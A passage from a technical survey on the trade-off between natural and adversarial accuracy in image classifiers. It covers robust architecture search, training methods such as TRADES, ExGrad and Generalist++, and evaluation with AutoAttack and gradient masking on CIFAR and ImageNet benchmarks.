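If the searches had ranked the networks correctly, robust accuracy would fall from the top row to the bottom while natural accuracy rose. On CIFAR-10, the last two networks instead dominated the first two. On CIFAR-100, the network that the search ranked least robust beat the other three on natural accuracy and under all five attacks, which left one best network instead of a range of compromises.

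Supernets have the same problem. Xie and colleagues found that the ranking of their networks changed greatly after training from scratch. In one case, the network that ended with the lowest natural and adversarial error had looked worse on both with the supernet's weights. Their supernet switched to a new architecture every 20 epochs during training, so only about 50 designs were trained directly, which may be part of the reason. In the bi-fidelity search, only 3 of the 16 retrained networks are undominated on natural accuracy and accuracy under PGD-20. The high-fidelity estimate could not prevent this, because it also uses the supernet's weights and differs from the low-fidelity one only in the number of images.

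Selection makes these errors worse. An accuracy near 50%, measured on 2,000 images, has a standard error of about 1.1 points. If 100 networks were equally robust and their measurement errors were independent, the best score among them would typically be about 2.8 points too high. A search that picks its front from over a thousand noisy scores therefore favours both good networks and those that scored high by chance. NSGA-II also carries its best networks from one generation to the next. As Liu and Jin describe it, MORAS scores only the new networks in each generation, so a single inflated score can keep a network in the population for the rest of the search.

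Rescoring the survivors on fresh images would remove some of this error, but only full training would remove the difference between short and long training. None of these three searches was compared with random sampling of the same number of networks, which would show how much the evolution contributes. Wu and colleagues' benchmark, NAS-RobBench-201, makes that comparison possible.

### Evolving the training settings

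One way to avoid retraining is to evolve networks while they train. *Multi-Objective Population Based Training* (Dushatskiy, Chebykin and colleagues, 2023) does this, but evolves the training settings instead of the architecture. It trains 32 copies of one network design at the same time, each with its own data-augmentation settings, which control how training images are randomly altered or partly covered. Each copy also has its own TRADES coefficient $\beta$, from 0 to 10, so the population contains different balances between the two losses.

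Every two epochs, the algorithm ranks the 32 networks on natural and robust accuracy. It replaces each of the worst eight with a copy of one of the best eight, weights included, and slightly changes the copied settings. A network's $\beta$ can therefore change several times during training. The ranking uses non-dominated sorting, but instead of crowding distance it uses a rule that repeatedly picks the network furthest from those already picked. This rule also keeps A, D and C from the five invented networks above. Dushatskiy and colleagues found it slightly better than crowding distance.

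They measured each front by its hypervolume, the area it covers relative to a reference point. On CIFAR-10 validation images, the method scored 35.4 on average over five runs, compared with 33.8 for random settings. They also divided the space of possible compromises into narrow sectors and counted how many contained a network. The method filled 9.6% of them, compared with 5.6% for the best version that first combined the two accuracies into one number. These results support ranking by dominance when the aim is a wide choice, although the experiments searched over training settings for a single small network design.

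One run took at most 25 hours on three GPUs and returned networks that were already trained. Some networks on the validation front fell behind others on the test images, but the average hypervolume dropped only from 35.4 to 35.0. The method can't search architectures because it copies weights between networks, which must therefore have the same design. Dong, Wang and colleagues (2026) therefore class it with training methods in their survey, *Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI*, and list MORAS, the bi-fidelity search, TAM-NAS and NERO-Net under architecture search.

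### NERO-Net: one score and no adversarial training

NERO-Net, from March 2026, returns to a single score. Valentim and colleagues combine natural accuracy $C$ with $A$, the share of correctly classified images that the network still gets right under FGSM:

$$F = \frac{17\,CA}{C + 16A}, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad \frac{17}{F} = \frac{16}{C} + \frac{1}{A}$$

The factor of 16 favours natural accuracy, but the balance also depends on the values of $C$ and $A$. At $C = 0.80$ and $A = 0.15$, a point of $A$ raises the score about 1.8 times as much as a point of $C$. At the values for the best network found, $C = 0.87$ and $A = 0.33$, a point of $C$ raises it about 2.3 times as much as a point of $A$. The score therefore steers the search towards robustness while robustness is very low, and back towards natural accuracy afterwards. Because $A$ only counts images that the network classifies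 correctly before the attack, a network that labels every image "cat" would appear perfectly robust. The search rejects such networks before running the attack.

Each generation has one parent and four children. Each of five runs evaluates 400 candidates and trains each for 10 to 30 minutes with ordinary training. Leaving out adversarial training reduces computation and is meant to isolate the architecture's contribution, since a defence could mask a weak design. The isolation is incomplete because the search also evolves the optimiser, learning rate and batch size.

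To test the architecture alone, Valentim and colleagues retrained the best evolved network and the search's hand-picked starting network ten times each with a fixed recipe. The starting network came from an earlier search for natural accuracy. With ordinary training, $A$ was 47.9% for the evolved network and 39.7% for the starting one, but both fell to almost zero under PGD-20.

Adversarial training reversed the order. Under AutoAttack, the evolved network classified 34% of all test images correctly and the starting network 40%, even though the evolved network has 26.7 million parameters and the starting network 3.4 million. (Valentim and colleagues report about 40% for the evolved network because they count only images it labels correctly before the attack.) They suggest that the larger network needs its own training recipe, which they have not yet tested. The evolved network did better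 against attacks that limit the total size of the change to an image instead of the change to each value. Under these attacks, it still correctly classified 71% of the images it had labeled correctly before, compared with 61% for the starting network.

A search that leaves out adversarial training therefore doesn't measure how robust a design becomes after that training, which is what matters most in use. Combining the two accuracies in one score also makes the search return a single compromise instead of a range. A researcher who wants a different balance has to change the factor of 16 and run the search again.

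## How is the balance set when the chosen network is trained?

Most of the searches so far finish with plain adversarial training, which leaves out the natural loss. Researchers can add it back at this stage in several ways. Studies comparing these methods mostly use two kinds of standard hand-designed networks, ResNets, which have skip connections between layers, and wide ResNets, which also have more filters per layer. WRN-28-4, for example, is a wide ResNet with 28 layers and four times the usual number of filters. These studies do not test whether searched architectures respond the same way.

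### Fixed weights

The simplest loss for the weights $\omega$ is a fixed mixture:

$$\min_{\omega}\ (1-\lambda)\,L_{nat}(\omega) + \lambda\,L_{adv}(\omega)$$

Plain adversarial training has $\lambda = 1$ and ordinary training has $\lambda = 0$. *Generalist++* (Wang, Mo and colleagues, 2025) compared $\lambda = 1$ with an even mixture of the two losses on CIFAR-10. On ResNet-18, the even mixture raised natural accuracy from 84.32% to 87.34% and lowered accuracy under AutoAttack from 44.37% to 40.06%. On a larger wide ResNet, the even mixture raised natural accuracy by 1.95 points and lowered accuracy under AutoAttack by 1.30 points.

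In TRADES, the coefficient $\beta$ sets the balance. Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *ExGrad*, trained WRN-28-4 on CIFAR-10 with three values of $\beta$ and averaged three runs for each:

| Training | Natural accuracy | PGD-20 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 83.00% | 53.41% | 49.12% |
| TRADES, $\beta = 3$ | 84.94% | 50.23% | 47.51% |
| TRADES, $\beta = 6$ | 84.21% | 52.33% | 49.53% |
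| TRADES, $\beta = 9$ | 82.40% | 53.12% | 49.88% |

Raising $\beta$ from 3 to 9 lowers natural accuracy by 2.5 points and raises accuracy under PGD-20 by 2.9. Most of the gain under AutoAttack comes from raising $\beta$ from 3 to 6, which adds 2.0 points and lowers natural accuracy by 0.7. Going from 6 to 9 adds only 0.35 points and lowers natural accuracy by 1.8. The 0.7-point drop is uncertain because natural accuracy at $\beta = 3$ had a standard deviation of 1.8 points between runs.

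Very small coefficients work badly. Hou and Liu (2026), in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, compared TRADES with another way to adjust the balance, which is to keep plain adversarial training but shrink the perturbation budget during training. They tested every ResNet-18 network at the full budget of 8/255:

| Training | Natural accuracy | PGD-20 at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
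| Adversarial training at 8/255 | 84.07% | 43.10% |
| Adversarial training at 4/255 | 88.51% | 36.57% |
| Adversarial training at 2/255 | 91.11% | 28.68% |
| TRADES, coefficient 2 | 81.92% | 41.50% |
| TRADES, coefficient 0.2 | 91.49% | 3.31% |

Training with a perturbation budget of 2/255 gives about the same natural accuracy as TRADES with a coefficient of 0.2, but 25 points more accuracy under attack. A likely reason is that a weak penalty does little to stop the network from relying on fragile features, whereas a small budget still trains it to resist small attacks. *Splitting the Difference on Adversarial Training* (2023) also reports that lowering the TRADES coefficient enough to match a rival method's natural accuracy removes almost all robustness to AutoAttack.

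TRADES results also need to be tested with a stronger attack than PGD-10. *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024) reports that some training runs on CIFAR-100 with $\beta = 3$ end with much higher accuracy under PGD-10 than under AutoAttack, while other runs that differ only in random seed do not. The study checks for gradient masking, in which the network's gradients mislead PGD so that it misses harmful perturbations. It treats much higher accuracy under PGD-10 than under Square as a sign of masking. Square, one of the four attacks in AutoAttack, uses only the network's outputs, so misleading gradients do not affect it.

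A limit on the natural loss can replace the weight, as in the NADAR search. Zhao and Kronqvist (2024), in *A constrained optimization approach to improve robustness of neural networks*, start from a trained network with weights $\hat{\omega}$ and a small set of attacked images that it misclassifies. They look for the smallest change to the weights that corrects all of these images and keeps the natural loss on the training data under a ceiling:

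$$\min_{\omega}\ \|\omega - \hat{\omega}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad L_{nat}(\omega) \le L_{nat}(\hat{\omega}) + \xi \ \text{ and every attacked image correct}$$

The allowance $\xi$ can be zero, but the problem may then have no solution if the set of attacked images is large. Zhao and Kronqvist prove that some finite set is enough to protect every correctly classified training image, but their proof requires attacked images dense enough to cover the whole region within the budget. With 3,072 input values, that would take far too many images to be practical. In practice the method corrects a few known failures and limits the loss of natural accuracy.

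### Conflict-aware training

A fixed weight also ignores how far the two gradients disagree at a given step. Xue, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Conflict-Aware Adversarial Training*, measure the disagreement between the gradients with respect to $\omega$ as

$$\mu = \|g_{nat}\|\,\|g_{adv}\|\,\big(1 - \cos(g_{nat}, g_{adv})\big)$$

The measure is zero when the gradients point the same way, and it shrinks as either gradient gets shorter. For the earlier gradients $(3, 1)$ and $(-1, 2)$, the product of the lengths is 7.07 and the cosine is −0.14, so $\mu$ is 8.07.

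Xue and colleagues prove that the perturbation budget limits this conflict. For a small perturbation $\delta$, the adversarial gradient is about $g_{nat} + H\delta$, where $H$ is the table of how the gradient changes with each input value. The two gradients then differ by $H\delta$, and expanding the squared length of that difference gives

$$\mu = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\|H\delta\|^2 - \big(\|g_{nat}\| - \|g_{adv}\|\big)^2\Big) \le \tfrac{1}{2}\|H\delta\|^2 \le \tfrac{1}{2}\,h\,\|\delta\|^2$$

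Here $h$ is the largest eigenvalue of $H^{\top}H$. An image has $d$ values and each can change by at most $\epsilon$, so $\|\delta\|^2$ is at most $d\epsilon^2$, and doubling the budget quadruples the bound. (The paper gives $d^2\epsilon^2$, which is looser than necessary.)

Xue and colleagues also tested whether the conflict actually grows, which an upper bound does not show. They trained a linear classifier to tell handwritten ones from twos, using the exact formula for the adversarial loss. As the budget rose from 0.05 to 0.3, $\mu$ grew almost quadratically, and both natural and adversarial accuracy fell.

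Their training method sets a target cosine $\gamma$ in advance. At each step it computes the actual cosine $\phi$ between the two gradients and updates the weights with

$$g_* = \begin{cases} g_{adv} + c\,g_{nat} & \text{if } \phi \le \gamma \\ g_{nat} & \text{if } \phi > \gamma \end{cases} \qquad c = \frac{\|g_{adv}\|}{\|g_{nat}\|}\left(\frac{\gamma\sqrt{1-\phi^2}}{\sqrt{1-\gamma^2}} - \phi\right)$$

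The factor $c$ is the amount of natural gradient that must be added to the adversarial gradient for the update's cosine with $g_{nat}$ to equal $\gamma$. For gradients of equal length with $\phi = 0.6$ and $\gamma = 0.8$, $c = 0.8 \times 0.8 / 0.6 - 0.6 \approx 0.47$. The equivalent loss is the adversarial loss plus $c$ times the natural loss. The paper instead puts the factor on the adversarial loss, which does not match its own update rule.

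The table applies the rule to two gradients of length 1 with $\gamma = 0.8$. The last two columns give the rate at which each loss falls for a small step, and a negative number means that the loss rises:

| Cosine $\phi$ | Update | Fall in natural loss | Fall in adversarial loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | $g_{nat}$ | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 0.79 | $g_{adv} + 0.03\,g_{nat}$ | 0.82 | 1.02 |
| 0.6 | $g_{adv} + 0.47\,g_{nat}$ | 1.07 | 1.28 |
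| 0 | $g_{adv} + 1.33\,g_{nat}$ | 1.33 | 1.00 |
| −0.6 | $g_{adv} + 1.67\,g_{nat}$ | 1.07 | 0.00 |
| −0.9 | $g_{adv} + 1.48\,g_{nat}$ | 0.58 | −0.33 |
| −1 | $g_{adv} + 1.00\,g_{nat}$ | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The rule never increases the natural loss, but it increases the adversarial loss once the cosine drops below −0.6, so it lacks MGDA's guarantee for both losses. The update also changes abruptly at the threshold, from almost entirely adversarial at 0.79 to entirely natural at 0.81. Xue and colleagues say that their update avoids the stall that occurs when an even mixture of exactly opposite gradients cancels out, but their formula also gives zero in that case.

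On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, the method with $\gamma = 0.8$ reached 86.59% natural accuracy and 74.42% accuracy under PGD, against 82.39% and 47.03% for an even mixture. The new method also mostly did better in plots for several values of $\gamma$ and $\lambda$, including when it fine-tuned pretrained transformers on photographs of birds and dogs. The gains were smaller on CIFAR-100.

The PGD figures are almost certainly too high. The same ResNet-18 network had only 35.17% accuracy under AutoAttack, less than half its PGD result. Its accuracy under PGD was still 70.33% at a budget of 32/255, four times the training budget, which is a common sign that an attack is failing. Xue and colleagues offer a test with Square as evidence against gradient masking, but the test was probably too weak to rule it out. Even a network with ordinary training kept 70.3% accuracy in that test, whereas Hou and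 Liu's ResNet-18 with ordinary training had 0% under AutoAttack at 8/255.

The even mixture in *Generalist++* reached 87.34% natural accuracy and 40.06% accuracy under AutoAttack on the same network design, both higher than the conflict-aware network's. The two studies used different training settings, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no reason to prefer the conflict-aware rule over a fixed weight. With $\gamma = 0.9$, natural accuracy rose to 90.09% and accuracy under AutoAttack fell to 24.72%, so $\gamma$ is another hand-set number that controls the compromise.

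### ExGrad and negative weights

ExGrad, an October 2026 method by Ye and colleagues, tries each candidate update and measures the result. They argue that neither a loss weight nor the angle between gradients shows what an update does to robustness. ExGrad uses the margin of an attacked image, which is the network's score for the correct class minus its highest score for any other class.

Besides the natural and adversarial gradients, ExGrad uses a third from adversarial weight perturbation (AWP). AWP changes the weights slightly in the direction that most increases the adversarial loss, computes the gradient there, and then restores the weights. Training with this gradient favours weights that stay robust when they shift a little. For each batch, ExGrad proceeds as follows:

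1. It attacks the images with PGD-10 and finds the AWP perturbation of the weights.
2. It computes the three gradients.
3. It takes a trial step along each one, a tenth the size of a normal step, records how the margin of every attacked image changes, and undoes the step.
4. It chooses coefficients $c$ for the three gradients, predicting the margins on the assumption that the measured changes add up.
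5. It takes one real step along the combined gradient.

The choice in step 4 favours images with small or negative margins, and has two restrictions:

$$c_{nat} + c_{adv} + c_{awp} = 1, \qquad \sqrt{c_{nat}^2 + c_{adv}^2 + c_{awp}^2} \le R$$

The solver can find the best coefficients for the predicted margins because the objective is concave and has only three unknowns. Unlike the weights in MGDA, the coefficients may be negative. In the runs with $R = 0.8$, the natural gradient had a negative coefficient in 58.4% of batches in the first epoch, and soon in almost all batches.

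The natural gradient can get a negative coefficient even when it improves robustness. The coefficients must add up to 1, so subtracting the weakest direction allows larger coefficients on the other two. Suppose the natural trial step raises the margin of a single image by 0.02, and the other two trial steps raise it by 0.05 and 0.06. With $R = 1$, the best coefficients are about −0.31, 0.52 and 0.80, for a predicted rise of 0.067.

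The combined update usually doesn't raise the natural loss either, because the other two gradients also have a large component along the natural gradient. If the natural gradient is $(1, 0)$ and the adversarial gradient is $(0.8, 0.6)$, then 1.3 times the adversarial gradient minus 0.3 times the natural gradient is $(0.74, 0.78)$. Its component along the natural gradient, 0.74, is positive, so a small step against it still lowers the natural loss. Ye and colleagues measured this component over the last 50 epochs of training. It was positive in every batch at $R = 0.8$, in 99% of batches at $R = 1.0$, and in 78% at $R = 1.2$.

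The radius $R$ largely determines the balance. The two restrictions keep the natural coefficient at or above −0.12 at $R = 0.8$, −0.33 at $R = 1.0$ and −0.53 at $R = 1.2$, and they rule out negative values if $R$ is under about 0.71. At $R = 1.0$, the natural coefficient averaged −0.326 at the best checkpoints, almost at the limit. When Ye and colleagues fixed all three coefficients at their averages, accuracy under PGD-20 was 58.35%, compared with 58.95% when they chose new coefficients for each batch. Most of the effect therefore comes from a constant mixture, and a researcher still has to choose $R$.

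The results under AutoAttack are more modest than those under PGD. All rows below use WRN-28-4. The budget is 8/255 on the CIFAR collections and 4/255 on ImageNet-100, a set of larger photographs in 100 categories, where the PGD attack has 10 steps instead of 20:

| Data | Training | Natural accuracy | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | AWP | 82.62% | 56.48% | 51.07% |
| CIFAR-10 | ExGrad, $R = 0.8$ | 83.75% | 56.51% | 51.25% |
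| CIFAR-10 | ExGrad, $R = 1.0$ | 81.19% | 58.95% | 50.71% |
| CIFAR-10 | ExGrad, $R = 1.2$ | 79.77% | 59.23% | 49.96% |
| CIFAR-100 | AWP | 53.96% | 31.28% | 25.78% |
| CIFAR-100 | ExGrad, $R = 0.8$ | 57.80% | 32.71% | 27.53% |
| ImageNet-100 | Plain adversarial training | 75.86% | 49.31% | 44.81% |
| ImageNet-100 | AWP | 73.02% | 49.09% | 43.21% |
| ImageNet-100 | ExGrad, $R = 0.8$ | 73.53% | 50.81% | 45.36% |

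On CIFAR-10, a larger radius raises accuracy under PGD but lowers both natural accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack. The solver measures margins on images attacked with PGD, so its gains are partly specific to that attack. The clearest improvement over AWP is on CIFAR-100, where natural accuracy is 3.8 points higher and accuracy under AutoAttack is 1.75 points higher. On ImageNet-100, ExGrad is about half a point more accurate under AutoAttack than plain adversarial training, but results varied by about that much between runs, and its natural accuracy is 2.3 points lower.

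Ye and colleagues also fixed the natural coefficient by hand and let the solver choose the other two, with $R = 1$:

| Natural coefficient | Natural accuracy | PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 84.91% | 55.53% |
| 0 | 83.27% | 56.44% |
| −0.1 | 81.81% | 57.12% |
| −0.2 | 81.17% | 57.40% |

They conclude that subtracting the natural gradient improves robustness more than leaving it out. The sweep supports this for PGD-20 but has no AutoAttack results, and the drop under AutoAttack at larger radii gives reason to doubt that the gain would carry over. The third gradient matters more than the negative sign, since ExGrad with only the natural and adversarial gradients reached 83.38% natural accuracy and 53.37% under PGD-20, almost the same as plain adversarial training.

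Ye and colleagues kept the checkpoint with the highest PGD accuracy on the test set. Choosing the best of 200 epochs this way makes the absolute figures somewhat optimistic. Using the same rule for every method reduces the bias in comparisons, but may still favour a method whose gains are specific to PGD. ExGrad takes 1.45 times as long per epoch as AWP and 1.72 times as long as plain adversarial training.

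This does not refute methods such as MGDA that look for a step that lowers both losses. ExGrad sets its coefficients only to raise adversarial margins, so nothing in its objective protects natural accuracy, which falls by 3.7 points in the sweep. A researcher who cares about both losses would need to add the natural margin to the solver's objective, which Ye and colleagues did not test.

### Training two networks and merging them

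*Generalist++* avoids mixing the losses in each update. It trains two networks with the same architecture, one on natural images and one on attacked images, and each can have its own optimiser and learning rate. A third network, the global learner, never trains directly. After each step its weights move slightly towards a mixture of the other two:

$$\omega_{global} \leftarrow 0.999\,\omega_{global} + 0.001\big(\gamma\,\omega_{adv} + (1-\gamma)\,\omega_{nat}\big)$$

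The two learners train separately for the first 75 of 120 epochs. After that, both restart from the global learner's weights every five epochs, which keeps them close enough for the mixture to work. The user keeps only the global learner, so the final network is no larger than usual. With PGD-10, an adversarial training step takes about eleven gradient computations and the natural learner adds one, so the extra compute should be below 10%.

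A researcher still sets the balance, now through $\gamma$ and the timing of the restarts. In tests on a version with a third learner, for attacks that limit the total size of the change, the best schedule kept full weight on the adversarial learner for most of training and then lowered it to zero. Restarting every epoch gave lower natural accuracy and higher accuracy under AutoAttack than restarting every five epochs. Wang and colleagues tuned these settings on CIFAR-10 and reused them on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, which suggests the settings transfer better than many loss weights.

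These are the CIFAR-10 results for the two-learner version at 8/255:

| Training | ResNet-18 natural | ResNet-18 AutoAttack | WRN-32-10 natural | WRN-32-10 AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 84.32% | 44.37% | 87.32% | 46.11% |
| TRADES, $\beta = 1$ | 87.88% | 40.32% | 87.20% | 49.81% |
| Two learners, merged | 89.09% | 46.07% | 91.03% | 52.91% |

The merged network beats both alternatives on both measures. Its gains over plain adversarial training are smaller on ImageNet with ResNet-50 and a budget of 4/255, at 1.5 points of natural accuracy and 0.9 points under AutoAttack.

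Part of the lead may come from averaging rather than from separating the tasks. The global learner is a moving average of weights over many steps, which is already well known to improve adversarial training. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang and colleagues list plain adversarial training with weight averaging, a technique from 2018, at 83.50% natural accuracy and 49.89% under AutoAttack on a close relative of ResNet-18. The merged ResNet-18 has 5.6 points more natural accuracy but 3.8 points less robust accuracy. The *Robust Alignment* method, from 2026, reached 82.76% and 51.65% in the same comparison, only 1.8 points more under AutoAttack than simple averaging and 0.7 points less natural accuracy. A new training method therefore needs a baseline with weight averaging to show what it adds.

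Wang and colleagues also prove that the global learner's expected error falls as the separate learners get closer to the best weights for their own tasks. The theorem assumes convex losses, but the losses of neural networks are not convex, so the argument rests mostly on the experiments.

### A network that takes the budget as an input

Hou and Liu try to avoid a single compromise. Their network receives the perturbation budget $\epsilon$ as an extra input along with the image. A small added module turns $\epsilon$ into a scale and a shift for each feature map $F(x)$ inside the network:

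$$F(x) \rightarrow \big(1 + \Gamma(\epsilon)\big) \odot F(x) + B(\epsilon)$$

The network can therefore process the same image differently for different budgets, and the module adds only 4.6% more parameters. Training draws a budget at random from 0, 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255, attacks the image within that budget, and lowers the resulting loss. A budget of zero gives the natural loss, so the probability $p$ of drawing zero acts as its weight:

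$$\min_{\omega}\ p\,L_{nat}(\omega) + \frac{1-p}{4} \sum_{\epsilon > 0} L_{adv}^{\epsilon}(\omega)$$

With $p$ at 3/7, the CIFAR-10 network based on ResNet-18 had 93.85% natural accuracy and 45.16% accuracy under PGD-20 at 8/255, compared with 84.07% and 43.10% for separate adversarial training at 8/255. Raising $p$ from 1/5 to 1/2 added 1.5 points of natural accuracy and left accuracy under PGD-20 about the same. On a larger wide ResNet, the same change added only 0.7 points of natural accuracy and lowered accuracy under attack by 4.6 points.

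The 93.85% figure requires setting the network's budget input to zero, and the 45.16% figure requires setting it to 8/255, so no single setting gives both. To get both, a user would have to know in advance whether an image was under attack. With the input always at 8/255, natural accuracy is 87.44%, and with the input always at zero, accuracy under PGD-20 at 8/255 is 11.68%. Hou and Liu acknowledge that the network needs the budget as an input and leave the case of an unknown budget to later work.

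AutoAttack also reverses the comparison at the largest budget:

| Network | Training | AutoAttack at 2/255 | AutoAttack at 4/255 | AutoAttack at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Adversarial training at the test budget | 75.03% | 56.07% | 31.29% |
| ResNet-18 | Budget as an input | 73.92% | 54.66% | 25.28% |
| WRN-28-10 | Adversarial training at the test budget | 77.53% | 63.09% | 37.51% |
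| WRN-28-10 | Budget as an input | 76.03% | 52.76% | 24.47% |

At the usual budget of 8/255, Hou and Liu's network is less robust than a separately trained one, by 6 points on ResNet-18 and 13 on the wide ResNet. This contradicts their claim that it matches or beats the best separately trained network at every budget under every attack. The baseline is itself weak, since plain adversarial training of ResNet-18 reached 46.74% under AutoAttack in the *Robust Alignment* experiments. Training over many budgets does give one network a range of settings, and its natural accuracy with the input at zero is close to that of ordinary training.

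## How should natural and robust accuracy be compared across networks?

Natural accuracy is measured by counting correct labels. Robust accuracy also depends on the attack used, and the lowest figure from any valid attack is the closest to the true value. A comparison of networks can mislead if the attack is weak, if the two accuracies are summarised badly, or if the networks differ in more than their architecture.

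### Where PGD goes wrong

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) traces many inflated results to two features of standard PGD, one of which is its fixed step size. The loss usually levels off after a few steps, so running PGD for longer adds little, and the number of steps is a poor guide to an attack's strength.

The other is the cross-entropy loss. Let $z_i$ be the network's raw score for class $i$ and $p_i$ the probability that softmax computes from the scores. For an image with correct label $y$, the gradient that PGD follows is

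$$\nabla_x \ell = \sum_{i \neq y} p_i \,\big(\nabla_x z_i - \nabla_x z_y\big)$$

Every term in the gradient contains the probability of a wrong class. With three classes and scores of 5, 3 and 1, the wrong classes have a combined probability of 13%, and the gradient is easy to follow. Multiplying all the scores by 100 changes no prediction, but the wrong classes now have probabilities of about $10^{-87}$ or less. The computer rounds these probabilities to zero, so the gradient also becomes zero. PGD then has no direction to move in, although the network is as easy to fool as before.

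Croce and Hein examined a published CIFAR-10 defence in which almost every entry of the gradient was zero. PGD barely reduced its accuracy. When they divided the scores by a constant, its robust accuracy under the same attack was much lower.

This is one form of gradient masking. Gradient masking can also come from operations without useful gradients, and a designer may introduce it unintentionally.

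### The four attacks in AutoAttack

Croce and Hein combined four attacks into AutoAttack, with the same settings for every network:

1. APGD-CE is PGD on the cross-entropy loss with an automatic step size. It starts with steps of $2\epsilon$. At set points in its 100 steps, it halves the step size if fewer than 75% of recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving. It then restarts from the best point so far.
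2. Targeted APGD-DLR uses the same steps with a different loss. It makes nine runs, each pushing the image towards a different wrong class.
3. Targeted FAB looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction, instead of the most damaging one within the budget.
4. Square tries random changes and keeps those that help. It uses up to 5,000 queries to the network and no gradients.

The loss in the second attack is the difference of logits ratio. Its untargeted form is

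$$\mathrm{DLR} = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i \neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

where $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest scores. For the scores 5, 3 and 1 it equals $-(5-3)/(5-1) = -0.5$, and it is still −0.5 after multiplying them by 100. Changing the loss mattered more than changing the steps. Averaged over 43 defended networks, the best fixed-step PGD on cross-entropy measured 54.84% robust accuracy, APGD on cross-entropy 54.00%, and APGD on the new loss 48.53%.

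An image counts towards robust accuracy only if the network labels it correctly and all four attacks fail. Using several attacks matters because each one can miss weaknesses in some defences. One defence kept 89.48% accuracy under APGD-CE but 0.00% under targeted APGD-DLR, and another kept 71.43% under Square but less than 1% under targeted APGD-DLR. The attacks can also succeed on different images, so the combined accuracy may be lower than the accuracy under any single attack.

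Croce and Hein re-evaluated 49 published networks with AutoAttack and, for all but one, measured a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported. The difference was more than 10 points for 13 networks and more than 30 points for 8. They recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test, but it can still overestimate robustness. *Auto-ART* cites a later attack that outperformed AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended networks.

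### ARNAS and its rivals under stronger attacks

Ou and colleagues compared ARNAS with ten other adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10. One of them, ABanditNAS-10, comes from a search that gradually drops the operations least likely to help robustness. These are five of the eleven networks:

| Network | Natural | FGSM | PGD-20 | PGD-100 | APGD-CE | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 85.95% | 58.46% | 50.49% | 49.92% | 49.11% | 47.46% |
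| AdvRush | 85.59% | 59.98% | 52.76% | 52.55% | 51.73% | 49.28% |
| NADAR | 86.23% | 60.46% | 53.43% | 53.06% | 52.64% | 50.44% |
| ABanditNAS-10 | 90.64% | 81.31% | 50.51% | 45.73% | 29.31% | 16.03% |
| ARNAS | 85.92% | 62.45% | 55.87% | 55.43% | 54.84% | 52.66% |

ABanditNAS-10 has the highest accuracy under FGSM, by 19 points. Its accuracy under PGD-20 is close to DenseNet-121's, and under AutoAttack it is the lowest of the eleven networks by a wide margin. From PGD-20 to AutoAttack, ABanditNAS-10 loses 34.5 points, while the other ten networks lose between 2.6 and 4.2.

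Gradient masking is a likely cause. Replacing PGD-100 with APGD-CE, which uses the same number of steps, lowers accuracy by 16 points, so PGD-100 was missing many harmful perturbations because of its fixed step size. Adding the remaining attacks lowers accuracy by another 13 points. Ou and colleagues conclude that the network is not really robust.

They also test whether masking inflates the ARNAS result, by attacking each network with images made to fool another one. These transferred attacks do not use the target's gradients, so it would be a sign of masking if they did more damage than a direct attack. ARNAS passes, keeping 66.8% to 78.4% accuracy under transferred attacks and 55.87% under a direct PGD-20 attack. But ABanditNAS-10 also passes, with 67.8% to 69.6% against 50.51%, even though AutoAttack reduces its accuracy to 16.03%. The transfer test therefore cannot rule out masking.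 ARNAS's small drop of 3.2 points from PGD-20 to AutoAttack is better evidence that its result is not inflated.

Its results on other image collections are harder to trust, because Ou and colleagues tested them only with FGSM and PGD-20. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 categories, the accuracies were:

| Network | Natural | FGSM | PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-34-12 | 52.10% | 27.82% | 24.83% |
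| PDARTS | 45.94% | 24.36% | 22.74% |
| ARNAS | 54.18% | 50.00% | 21.49% |

ARNAS is the least robust of the three networks under PGD-20, although Ou and colleagues present the FGSM result as a sign that searched networks transfer well to harder tasks. ARNAS loses 28.5 points of accuracy from FGSM to PGD-20, compared with 3.0 for the wide ResNet. The same pattern revealed gradient masking in ABanditNAS-10 on CIFAR-10, so masking may be responsible here as well.

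The CIFAR-100 result is more convincing. ARNAS reached 29.54% accuracy under PGD-20 and 58.18% on natural images, while PDARTS, which was found by searching for natural accuracy alone, reached 25.83% and 58.41%. ARNAS's accuracy under FGSM and PGD-20 differed by only 3 points. On SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, ARNAS's accuracy fell from 95.84% on natural images to 92.02% under PGD-20. This drop of under 4 points, compared with 30 on CIFAR-10, needs checking with AutoAttack.

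### The front and its hypervolume

Three of the eleven networks, ARNAS, NADAR and ABanditNAS-10, are on the Pareto front for natural accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack. NADAR dominates DenseNet-121 and AdvRush. If FGSM replaced AutoAttack, ABanditNAS-10 would be best on both criteria and the only network on the front.

Hypervolume reduces a front to one number, the area it covers above a reference point. This point is a pair of accuracies that counts as worth nothing. Each network covers a rectangle between the reference point and its own position, and overlapping parts count once. The table adds the rectangles from left to right, so that each entry is the new area:

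| Network | Reference 80% natural, 40% robust | Reference 80% natural, 10% robust |
|---|---|---|
| ARNAS | 5.92 × 12.66 = 74.9 | 5.92 × 42.66 = 252.5 |
| NADAR | 0.31 × 10.44 = 3.2 | 0.31 × 40.44 = 12.5 |
| ABanditNAS-10 | 0 | 4.41 × 6.03 = 26.6 |
| Total | 78.2 | 291.7 |

With the first reference point, ABanditNAS-10 adds no area, because its robust accuracy is below 40%. With the second, it adds more than NADAR does. Removing ABanditNAS-10, the least robust of the eleven networks, from the front would then reduce the area by 26.6. Removing ARNAS, the most robust, would reduce it by only 13.1, since NADAR covers most of the same area.

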